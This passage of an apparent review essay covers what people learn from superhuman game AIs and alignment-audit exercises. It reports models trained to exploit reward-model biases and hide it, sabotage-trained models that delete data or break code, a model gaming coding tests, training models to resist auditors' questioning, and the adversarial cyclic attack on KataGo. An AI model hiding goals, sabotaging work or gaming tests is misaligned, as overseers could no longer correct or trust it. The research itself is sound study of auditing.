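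The experiment measures how well people play with an adviser, so it provides little evidence about learning. A newcomer who copies a good move may not know what to do on the next turn. Because advice was randomly assigned, the experiment could have tested for learning by comparing play on turns without advice that came after several advised turns with play on turns without advice that came after none. The random assignment also means that a player may carry a suggested plan into a turn that counts as having no advice, so the true benefit of advice may be larger than the estimate.

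### Watching an expert program before playing it

In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) tested 75 beginners at Connect 4, a game in which players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. The beginners played three games, watched an expert program play three and then played three more. Their opponent was a program trained with MuZero, an algorithm that learns to plan ahead.

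While watching, each group of 15 people saw either no explanation, the name of the next move, the move with its estimated value, or a reason for the move, such as "Play column 6 because it blocks the opponent from a win." An exact set of rules picked the reasons for one group, and a neural network that was sometimes wrong picked them for another.

Another 105 beginners played Lunar Lander, in which a player fires engines to land a spacecraft gently between two flags. They watched the program land once. Because the program acts many times a second, almost every action came with a list of reasons, such as moving towards the centre, slowing down, reducing tilt and saving fuel. So the researchers also tried versions that kept only the most urgent reasons, grouped repeated actions into one instruction, or did both.

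| Explanation while watching | Change in score, Connect 4 | Change in score, Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Next move only | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Move and its value | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Reasons picked by exact rules | +0.26 | not tested |
| All reasons picked by the network | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| Urgent reasons only | not tested | +0.03 |
| Reasons grouped over time | not tested | +0.10 |
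| Urgent reasons, grouped over time | not tested | +0.16 |

In Connect 4, people who saw the network's reasons improved more than people who saw moves, values or no explanation. In Lunar Lander, the full list of reasons was no better than no explanation, but the shortest version helped. This fits the idea behind the cognitive window, although Das and colleagues designed their experiment for other purposes and didn't measure how much effort each explanation took.

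The Connect 4 score makes the gain hard to interpret. Players earned 10 points for a winning move, 5 for blocking a win and 1 for making three in a row or taking a central position. Their score was the total divided by the number of moves. The score therefore rewarded nearly the same concepts that the explanations taught. A player who loses after ten moves, with two blocks, three central moves and one three in a row, scores 1.4, which is higher than the 1.2 for a player who wins in ten moves with two central moves.

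The experiment shows that people applied the ideas they were taught, which is more than repeating them in a questionnaire, but it doesn't show that they won more games. The network's reasons added about 0.25 points per move compared with no explanation, equivalent to one extra block every 20 moves. A player can make at most 21 moves in a game.

The network also learned to match board positions with ready-made reasons rather than extracting them from the program's own calculations. "It blocks a win" can be an excellent lesson even if the program chose the column for some other reason. The difference between the stated reason and the actual one would matter more to a blue team trying to find out what an attacker wants.

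People in every group, including those who had seen no explanation, tended to believe that they had improved.

### How long the lessons last

Most of these tests came shortly after the lesson. The Island Game experiment took about an hour, and a session of Connect 4 or Lunar Lander took about 20 minutes. The tests show that people can use what they have learned without the explanation in front of them, but not whether they still remember it the next day.

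The chess experiment goes further, because participants played their first games on the second and third days before getting any new help. Das and Chernova found no significant improvement within a day, but the differences between the groups grew from day to day. This suggests that participants retained what they had learned for at least one night. Whether they would retain it for a month without practice is unknown, and Das and Chernova leave long-term effects to later research. Cyber defenders would often need to retain it for longer than a month, because the Locked Shields exercise takes place once a year.

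The opponents also played more consistently than an adaptive attacker would. Stockfish responds to each move, but it doesn't adjust to a player's habits or change how it chooses its moves. An experiment on adaptation would have to change the opponent's policy after the lesson and measure how soon people noticed.

### Good play and a particular opponent's weakness

The two-pairs rule works against anyone, because once X has two pairs and O has none, X can win however well O plays. Most of what people were taught in these experiments is similarly general, since a good chess endgame or curling shot remains good when the opponent changes. The ideas that grandmasters have learned from the chess program AlphaZero are general too. They improve the grandmasters' chess but don't give them a way to beat AlphaZero.

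Exploiting a particular opponent's weakness can gain far more, but only while the weakness lasts. In Moisan and Gonzalez's hacking game, every three rounds, a defender who watches twice and then skips once gains 6 points against the adaptive attacker, while one who watches equally often but at random loses an average of 4 against any attacker. But the pattern is easy to spot. An attacker that noticed it would hack only in the skipped rounds, and the defender would lose 14 points every three rounds, made up of 2 for each of the two rounds spent watching when there was no hack and 10 for the hack.

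An experiment could compare the two kinds of lesson. One group of defenders would learn a sound general defence from an AI, a second would learn a flaw in one attacker's policy, and a third would practise against that attacker for the same amount of time. All three groups would then face the original attacker and a retrained version of it, without help. If the second group did best against the original but lost its lead against the retrained version, trainers would know that they had taught people to beat one program and would need to replace the lesson whenever that program changed.

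## Observations and tests of expert Go, chess and video-game players

Go professionals have improved their general play by studying with AI programs far stronger than themselves, and one Go expert learned from AI how to exploit a flaw that makes some of those programs lose. These cases come from full games at a high level, and some cover several years, while the lessons for novices lasted a few days at most. But researchers didn't randomly assign experts to learn from AI, so it is harder to tell what caused their improvement.

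### Go professionals after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Professionals used to learn mainly by going over each other's games and discussing the moves in groups. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one, playing many unorthodox moves. DeepMind later published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself but never released the program, so players could see its moves but had to guess the reasons for them.

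The open-source program Leela Zero, released in October 2017, gave Go players much more information. Used with study tools such as Lizzie, it showed candidate moves for any position, the estimated chance of winning after each one, and the predicted moves that would follow. A player who disagreed could try another move and see how the program would exploit it.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used the delay between these two events to compare what professionals learned from each. They collected 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals had played between January 2014 and March 2020, and had Leela Zero compare each move with its own choice:

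gap = V(position after the program's move) − V(position after the player's move)

V is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the program's move gives a 55% chance and the player's move gives 52%, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average gap was about 3.5 points.

The gap barely narrowed in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory but narrowed clearly after the release of Leela Zero. The improvement came in each player's first 50 moves. From the 51st move to the 140th, professionals played no better than before, perhaps because positions that late are too complicated and too varied for general lessons to apply. The pattern resembles the result of Das and Chernova's chess experiment, in which highlighting the best move without giving reasons brought no reliable benefit.

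South Korean men must serve in the military for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29, which provided a partial comparison group. Players in the armed forces could enter at most one tournament a month and had neither the time nor the computers to study with AI. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), an earlier version of the research, compares how the gap changed for these players and for everyone else. A negative number in this table means players with access to AI improved more. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

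| Period, compared with the time before AlphaGo | Difference in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Between AlphaGo's victory and Leela Zero | −0.076 | −0.34 to +0.18 |
| After Leela Zero | −0.278 | −0.46 to −0.09 |

The second period was the only one in which players with access to AI improved reliably more than those in the armed forces. Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from the AI's "reasoning processes" and not from its moves alone. The table supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second, because the intervals overlap and the benefit of seeing AlphaGo's moves may have been as large as the benefit of the tools.

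Military service might also have weakened people's play for reasons unrelated to AI. Shin and colleagues checked this by looking at players who had served in 2015, before AlphaGo's victory, and found no reliable effect of service on the gap.

### What else changed in 2016 and 2017

Professionals had a year and a half to learn from AlphaGo's moves before the tools arrived, so some of the later improvement may have been a delayed effect of those moves. The military comparison doesn't rule this out, because players in the armed forces were cut off from discussions of the moves as well as from the tools.

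There is also some doubt about when the improvement began. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined the first 30 moves of 24,973 major games that 1,241 professionals from several countries played between 2015 and 2019. They date the change to February 2017, when an older program, Leela, adopted a method like AlphaGo's. Before then, professionals' moves were on average 2.47 points worse than the program's. Afterwards, the gap shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30%.

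February 2017 is eight months before the release of Leela Zero, in the period when, according to Shin and colleagues, players could see only an AI's moves. If some players were already using Leela to evaluate positions, tools may have contributed to the small improvement in that period, and the effect of AlphaGo's moves alone would be even smaller. However, the two influences are hard to separate because DeepMind published AlphaGo's games against itself in the same period.

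The AI also gave players an opponent they could practice against at any time. To test whether extra practice could explain the improvement, Choi and colleagues looked at Crazy Stone, a Go program released in 2015 that was much weaker than professionals. They found no improvement after its release, so having a program to practice against was not enough by itself. But the comparison can't separate the effect of playing against a very strong program from the effect of reading its evaluations.

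Whether the tools explained anything is also debatable. Choi and colleagues point out that AI feedback shows players whether a move is good but not why. The chance of winning and the likely continuation are a value and a forecast, not reasons. Beginners at Connect 4 who saw a move and its value did not improve. Professionals probably got more out of the same kind of display because they could test their own ideas against the program and use knowledge from years of full-time play to work out the reasons. A new member of a blue team may not be able to do that.

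Among professionals, players under 27 improved by 0.2 to 0.27 points more than older players. Choi and colleagues had no records of who used the programs, so the younger players may have used them more or learned more from the same use. The younger players' win rate against older ones rose from 53.1% to 58.5%. In a model that adjusts for other differences, the increase was only 2.4 percentage points, and better opening moves accounted for about a fifth of it.

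### Did professionals only memorise the program's moves?

Someone who has memorised the openings an AI plays most often will seem to have improved until the opponent plays something else. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, using 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

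About 40% of the moves matched the choice of KataGo, the strong open-source program that Shin and colleagues used to evaluate moves. The remaining moves showed a similar improvement. This is only moderate evidence against memorisation, because study tools display several good moves at once, and a memorised second-best move would be counted as not copied from the program.

Two other tests are more convincing. Players' replies improved when an opponent had just departed from the program's choices, so that a memorised sequence would no longer have applied. Their play from move 21 to move 50 also improved, although 99% of games no longer matched any previously recorded sequence by move 21. The professionals had apparently learned something they could apply to new positions. A blue team needs the same ability when an attacker departs from its usual route.

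After AI arrived, professionals also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before 2016, the first new move in a game was about 0.61 points worse than other moves, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse. These figures do not show that novelty itself made people play better, and Shin and colleagues leave the question of cause open.

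### Chess players had a different history

In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players and found no similar leap when neural-network programs reached chess in the late 2010s. The new programs did not significantly affect the best players, which suggests that a stronger program does not always make experts improve. The quality of play had mostly risen steadily over four decades. The only marked jump was among the youngest top players in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet became widely available.

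The difference between the games may come from the programs players already had. Chess programs could match the best humans by the late 1990s, so neural networks improved on a tool chess players had used for about 20 years, whereas Go professionals had never had a program that could correct them. The best chess players may also have had less room to improve. Under either explanation, a team that already trains with a strong AI may gain little from a stronger one.

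The professionals' improvement in Go didn't put them within reach of the programs. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had a rating above 3,900 on the Elo scale, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. The scale converts a difference in rating d into an expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A difference of 1,285 points gives a win probability of about 0.0006, or one win in 1,600 games. The figure is rough, because ratings that high come only from games between programs. But nobody could expect to close such a gap by playing openings 0.76 points better.

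### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters

Go professionals had to find the lessons in their programs' evaluations for themselves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract lessons from the chess program AlphaZero and teach them to people. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself rather than from human games, so its play may contain ideas that people have never had.

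When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible lines of play. Its neural network turns every position in those lines into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues took a line that AlphaZero preferred and a worse one, and searched for another list of numbers, v, that tells them apart at each step:

v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

The dot means that corresponding numbers are multiplied and the results added. Many lists can satisfy this condition, so Schut and colleagues looked for one whose entries have a small total size, which tends to make most of them zero. They treat the resulting v, which picks out only the few numbers that matter, as a concept.

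Suppose each position had only two numbers, (3, 5) at one step of the preferred line and (3, 2) at the same step of the worse line. The list v = (0, 1) turns these into scores of 5 and 2 by dropping the first number, which is the same in both lines. If the plan was to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

Most concepts found this way could be useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They tested whether a concept was teachable by showing another AI positions that illustrated it and checking whether that AI then played similar positions better. They tested whether it was new by comparing the numbers the network computed for AlphaZero's games with those for human games, and kept concepts that contained information found only in the numbers for AlphaZero's games.

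Schut and colleagues presented the surviving concepts, which had no names, as chess positions with AlphaZero's solutions. In one position, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

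Four of the world's best grandmasters, including former and current world champions, tried to solve chess positions that used particular concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's moves and tried to solve more positions that used the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's moves more often after this lesson, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind the moves.

All four grandmasters received the lesson, so there was no comparison group. They may have improved because they had warmed up, or because the later positions happened to suit them better. They may also have noticed that the answer was usually a surprising move and started to look for one. Comparing them with a second group that studied ordinary AlphaZero games for the same amount of time would have shown whether the filtered concepts added anything.

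Schut and colleagues also chose the grandmasters for their ability to recognise an idea from examples alone, without anyone having to put it into words. Few people have this ability. Less expert learners might learn nothing from the same positions, or might need written reasons like those that helped beginners at Connect 4.

The test counted how often the grandmasters chose the same move as AlphaZero, which is close to measuring how well they could predict it. That happens to be useful for a blue team. The grandmasters did not play against AlphaZero, and the test doesn't show that they won more games afterwards.

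### A flaw in KataGo that a person could exploit

Beating a program is a different problem from learning to play like it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that was trained only to beat KataGo and won most of its games with the cyclic attack, a trick that would fail against a competent human.

In Go, stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group. The opponent captures a group by filling every empty point that touches it. A group that encloses two separate holes is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

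The attack can be shown on a seven-by-seven board. White (○) is the attacker, and Black (●) plays as KataGo might:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 2 | · | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | · |
| 3 | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ○ |
| 4 | ○ | ● | · | ○ | · | ● | ○ |
| 5 | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ○ |
| 6 | · | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | · |
| 7 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |

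White began with the stone at D4 and let Black surround it with a closed ring of stones, or cycle. White then surrounded the ring from outside, leaving C4 and E4 as the only empty points that touched it.

Black can no longer save the ring. If Black plays C4, White plays E4 and captures 13 stones at once. If Black plays elsewhere, White plays C4. Black can then capture the two white stones by playing E4, but this leaves a single hole too small to divide in two, and White can fill it to capture the ring.

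Black should have acted earlier by connecting the ring to safe stones outside or breaking through White's wall while it still had gaps. KataGo tends to evaluate such a ring as safe until it is too late. On a full-size board, the ring is much larger and the danger develops slowly. In one of the published games, the attacker had loosely surrounded the ring by move 133 and captured it around move 237, so KataGo had about 50 turns to respond.

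One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacking program's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. The expert beat KataGo and Leela Zero even when each program could search 100,000 positions per move, a setting at which top professionals normally can't win. The expert also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest program available on a popular Go server, and won a game after giving it a nine-stone head start.

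This was one person who already knew the game well and had helped carry out the research, so we can't infer much about how many people could learn the attack or how long they would need. A comparison group is less important here than for the grandmasters, because experts who don't know the attack almost never beat these programs. Luck or a little extra practice can't explain 14 wins in 15 games.

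Like the grandmasters, the expert learned from recorded games, but these games showed the AI losing. Someone who studies an AI's best games learns its strengths but may not learn its weaknesses. The organisers of a cyber exercise own the red-team software, so they could train a defending program to beat a copy of it, then let the blue team study how the defending program won.

### What happened when KataGo's developers tried to repair it

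KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an existing attacking program, after the researchers adapted it, won 65% of its games against a repaired version of KataGo from December 2023. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from newer attacks. The researchers then trained another attacker, which won 56% of its games against a version from May 2024, even though KataGo could search 65,536 positions per move.

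The later attacks still captured a ring, but the ring that beat the 2024 version was longer and larger than the original, and the attackers used different arrangements of stones inside it. These differences hardly affect the best way to play, and a human could handle all of them easily.

The lower win rates suggest that the repairs helped. They may have reduced the range of attacks that work, or at least made attacks harder to carry out. The researchers also tested two defences of their own: repeated rounds of attack and repair, and a different kind of neural network. Attackers newly trained against each defence could still beat it.

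The 65% and 56% are results for attacking programs, and a person using the same ideas might do worse. They still give some indication of how long such a lesson stays useful. Someone who had memorised the exact shape from 2022 would have needed a new one by 2024, but if they understood that KataGo misjudged rings, they would at least have known what kind of shape to look for.

### OpenAI Five's public matches

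A few people have found ways to beat a strong AI without a specially trained attacker or an explanation to guide them. The program OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. On 13 April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI then let the public play against the program online from 18 to 21 April, to find out whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently.

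Although OpenAI Five defeated the world champions and won the great majority of these games, a few teams beat it repeatedly. OpenAI counted every abandoned game as a win for the program, because the program never quit. This makes its record look a little better than it would if every team had played to the end.

The repeated wins don't show how much those teams learned. The teams may have found a weakness, or they may have been very good from the start. Teams also chose whether to enter and how often to play. Those with a promising idea had reason to come back, and those that had lost badly could leave, so the teams with the most practice were probably not typical. Comparing each team's early and late games would help only if the losing teams had kept playing too.

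Knowledge of an AI opponent's habits can quickly become obsolete. Early in training, OpenAI Five prioritized large group fights over gathering resources, and it fell far behind if the other team avoided fighting at the start. Later it still relied on group fights when it was ahead, but it had learned to avoid them and gather resources when it was behind. A team that had prepared by watching the early version would have expected fights in situations where the later version avoided them.

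## Audit exercises that hide a flaw or goal in a model

The teams that repeatedly beat OpenAI Five may have found a real weakness, but nobody had a list of its weaknesses to check this against. In an audit exercise, the red team plants a flaw or goal in a model and keeps a record of it. The blue team investigates the model and wins by describing what the red team planted.

An auditor only has to identify the flaw or goal hidden in the model, whereas a defender in the attack game had to anticipate the attacker, choose a reply and make it in time. Explanations should help more directly with diagnosis than with any other part of a defender's job, but a successful audit doesn't show that the auditor could beat the model.

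The organisers know the answer, so they can score the blue team without relying on how confident it is. They can also include harmless models and count false alarms. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, the red team trains two similar image models, one of them partly on data with a hidden harmful behaviour, and the blue team tries to pick the compromised one. Guessing would win half of these games. But a model can also have faults that nobody planted, and an auditor who reports one may get no credit, as in the search for known faults that Khanna and colleagues scored.

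### Four human teams and one hidden goal

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an influential exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human judges. Reward models have systematic biases, so a language model can earn high scores by exploiting them instead of answering well. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the red team trained a model to exploit such biases and hide that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated the model.

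Noticing a model's odd habits is much easier than working out the goal behind them. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes an audit target with one hidden motivation and dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. A team could list twenty of these habits without seeing what connects them, but if it finds the motivation, it can also predict habits it hasn't seen yet.

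*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later set of audit exercises, reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Marks and colleagues also introduced a way to question a model indirectly, by having it write the user's next message. A model that has learned to keep a secret when it answers as the assistant may reveal it when it writes as the user. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes the teams' success to another technique, the sparse autoencoder, which is a tool for reading a model's internal numbers.

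Four teams are too few to establish which technique made the difference. Even if the one losing team had been the only team without a particular tool, there would be a one in four chance of that happening if the tool were useless. Teams also differ in skill. A team that can read a model's internal numbers may have other privileges, such as searching the training data, so its success may come from the extra access and not from the explanation.

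### What a sparse autoencoder shows

For each piece of text that a language model processes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The numbers have no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each list from a few recurring patterns, called features:

activations ≈ f₁ × pattern 1 + f₂ × pattern 2 + …

"Sparse" means nearly all the strengths f are zero at any one moment. For instance, the list (6, 3, 1) could be written as 3 × (2, 1, 0) plus 1 × (0, 0, 1), with every other pattern unused. Researchers find out what a feature represents by reading the passages in which it is strongest or having a language model summarise them.

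*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to promote an invented dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse. The researchers subtracted the part of the activations that features from other models could account for and trained a sparse autoencoder on the rest. One feature was strongest in passages such as "Assistant: Consider Lunaria Mousse" and "signature mousse cakes", so reading them nearly tells an auditor what the model was trained to promote.

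The researchers found the feature by comparing conversations where the planted goal appeared with conversations where it didn't, an advantage an auditor would lack. The brand name was also in the text, so someone reading the same conversations might have noticed it without the tool.

An auditor who doesn't know where to look has to choose among thousands of features. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, rank them with this formula:

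score = average strength in the conversation × log(1 / share of all text where the feature is active)

Suppose a feature for questions has an average strength of 10 and is active in half of all text. With natural logarithms, its score is 10 × 0.69 = 6.9. A feature for female speakers has an average strength of 4 but is active in a thousandth of all text, so its score is 4 × 6.9 = 27.6. The auditor sees the second feature first, which is useful if the model's hidden assumption is that the user is a woman.

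### Choosing hidden triggers from pictures

Earlier work tested whether ordinary people could diagnose an image classifier. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to mislabel pictures that contained any of 12 triggers, which were of three kinds. For example, a smiley-face sticker made the network label a picture "bullfrog", a fork that happened to be in a photo made it label the photo "cicada" about 31% of the time, and redrawing a photo in the style of elephant skin made it label the photo "ice cream".

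Nine tools generated pictures of whatever would push the network towards each wrong label. The trigger for "cicada" was a fork, so a good tool would produce something that looks like a fork. Ten groups of 100 people saw pictures from either one tool or all nine, and each person picked each trigger from eight options.

People using the best single tool were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. People who saw pictures from all nine tools did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. No tool reliably helped people find the style triggers.

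The participants never examined the network, so the survey measured how well a picture conveyed the right idea. It didn't compare the pictures with another way of searching, such as pasting stickers onto photos and watching the labels change. Choosing from eight options is also much easier than a real audit, where nobody supplies a list that includes the answer.

Casper and colleagues gave 16 saliency-map methods pictures that already contained the trigger. Even with this help, most of the methods struggled to highlight the trigger better than a simple edge-finding program.

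*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a follow-up that invited other researchers to beat the 49% and find four secret triggers. One entry set a new record by training an image generator to produce likely triggers. Five entries guessed the secret triggers without a list of options and together got 15 of 20 right, with two entries finding all four. The entries still failed to reveal the style triggers.

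Specialists made these open guesses with tools that many of them had built, so the results are weak evidence of what a typical defender could do. One of the two perfect entries also compared the altered network with an ordinary one and listed the concepts that affected only the altered network. Exercise organisers could give the blue team an unaltered copy for this comparison, but a real intruder would not provide one.

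### One auditor, five models and two hours

A more recent exercise paired a human auditor with an AI agent. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, Claude's developer, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Two other versions had no such training. The agent tested all five, producing about 2,100 conversations. The auditor, a researcher who regularly does such audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

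The researcher classified all five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would achieve this one time in 32. The agent's summaries and average scores had exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

The researcher found the evidence against the other two by reading the individual conversations that the agent had scored as most concerning or bizarre. In one, a model's written reasoning mentioned its hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. Such examples didn't stand out in the averages because even the harmless versions often misbehaved erratically.

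The agent helped here by giving people a ranked record of the model's behaviour that they could check. No auditor worked without the agent, so we can't tell how much time the ranking saved. The saboteurs were also easy to catch because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to hide.

### AI auditors with and without tools

Human audits are hard to repeat because someone who has learned the answer can't do the same exercise again, and there are too few experts for a large trial. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* proposed using AI auditors instead, because they can repeat an exercise as often as needed without remembering the answer.

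In the game from Marks and colleagues, one AI auditor found the hidden goal in 13% of runs, and it tended to fixate on its first idea. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. However, its researchers had developed the auditor on the same game. The auditor also lost track during long investigations in ways that a person wouldn't, so the tools that helped it most may not be the best for people.

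Anthropic's later paper *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* describes a tool that turns activations into ordinary sentences. AI auditors with this tool outperformed baselines and could succeed even without access to the training data.

*AuditBench* made the comparison on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and sometimes had one other tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was correct.

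| What the AI auditor had besides chat | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper AI | 58.0% |
| Conversations in which the model writes the user's part, set up by a helper AI | 53.2% |
| First words of the model's replies, written by a helper AI | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| A setting that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

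The three best tools only extract more text from the model, and none reads its activations. They did no better than chat without the helper AI to write varied prompts. Cywiński and colleagues had found a similar ranking in their experiments with secrets. Sparse autoencoders improved a small AI auditor's guesses more than simple baselines did, but starting the model's reply with words like "My secret is:" improved them more.

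Sparse autoencoders helped little overall in *AuditBench*, but they helped considerably with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the auditor found this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features about regulation and criticism of government, asked about them, and succeeded in 8 of 16. It did better still with two of the prompting tools in the table, finding it in 15 of 16.

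The auditor often failed to reach a diagnosis even when good evidence was available. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder revealed features about the format of programming problems, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. In other cases the auditor didn't use the tool or followed false leads. The honesty setting also made models report faults they didn't have.

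### Is it the tool or the questions?

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) argues that a tool's apparent benefit may come from better questioning. Suppose an auditor sees a feature for regulation and asks the model about regulation, and the answer reveals the hidden flaw or goal. Another auditor might have asked the same question without the tool, by working through a list of policy topics.

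To rule this out, they gave every AI auditor the same cases to study. Each of 720 small language models learned a hidden yes-or-no rule about ten facts. For example, a model might violate a safety policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70. A third of the models had also learned to state their real rule, a third had learned to state a false one, and a third had no training in giving reasons. The auditor saw ten random cases with the model's decisions, along with the output of one tool or none, and then predicted the model's decisions in new cases.

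| What the auditor had besides the ten cases | No trained reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Best gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

A gradient method estimates how much a small change in each fact would shift the model's decision, which is the idea behind many saliency maps. A sparse autoencoder can show that the model represents oversight as low, but that doesn't mean its decision depends on oversight. When Zhong and colleagues used the tools' signals to separate the facts in the rule from other facts, sparse autoencoders did no better than chance and gradient methods did much better.

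They also derived a limit on what any tool can add to the best possible accuracy:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

I is the information about the model's next decision that the tool's output adds to the ten cases, the stated reasons and the facts of the new case. If I is 0.02, measured with natural logarithms, the tool can raise the auditor's accuracy in predicting that decision by at most 10 percentage points. If the auditor could have learned everything in the tool's output from the model's answers, I is zero and the tool doesn't improve accuracy.

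Reading the models' stated reasons helped auditors more than any tool when those reasons were true. False reasons lowered accuracy slightly, within the margin of error, but auditors who read them named the irrelevant facts more often than expected by chance (21.8% against 15.2%). A blue team that can question an AI attacker should therefore check the attacker's answers against its moves.

### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

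A tool may succeed in an audit because the red team's training left unusually clear traces. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with 61 small models that each had one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. They planted each habit using several training methods and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often.

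How well the interpretability tools worked still depended greatly on the training method. Habits were often harder to find when the researchers had built them into a model's ordinary training than when they had added them afterwards. Habits that a model had learned from another model's answers were generally much harder to find. Sparse autoencoders gave so little usable information that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

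*How to train your model organism* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It retrained 80 models on hidden rules like those in *Pando*, using a different method. One tool's ability to recover the rules improved most in the models whose general abilities had improved most. So a blue team's score in an audit exercise depends partly on how the red team trained the target.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour that had arisen naturally rather than for planted flaws. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers. The names of the code's two inputs, "max" and "min", had apparently misled it, because it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

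An AI predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and judged whether a proposed edit would change the model's behaviour. Three interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped in audits of planted flaws. Models from two other companies gave the same result, so a weak auditor probably doesn't explain it. Karvonen had led the development of one of the tools, so a bias against it is unlikely.

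The tools usually revealed both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues checked one tool's sentences and found that they explicitly stated cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The predictor had to guess the connection, and could often do so just as well from the conversation alone. A blue team needs the connection because it has to know what to change to stop an attack.

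### The target does not respond

None of these target models learned from the investigation, however many questions the auditor asked. The exercises therefore resemble a blue team studying a fixed red-team program between rounds more than one facing an adaptive attacker, which could drop the habit that exposed it.

Before the audits began, the red team in *AuditBench* trained its models to withhold their secrets under questioning. It told a language model to play a target and used automated prompts to trick it into confessing. Another AI rewrote the confessions to remove the secret, and the red team trained the actual targets on the rewritten answers. A stricter version of this training also penalised the original confessions. On models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stricter training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage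 points, and 9 of 12 did worse than chat. An attacker that retrained between rounds on the blue team's earlier questions could make that team's tools less effective in the same way.

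## Live cyber exercises and tools that explain AI attackers

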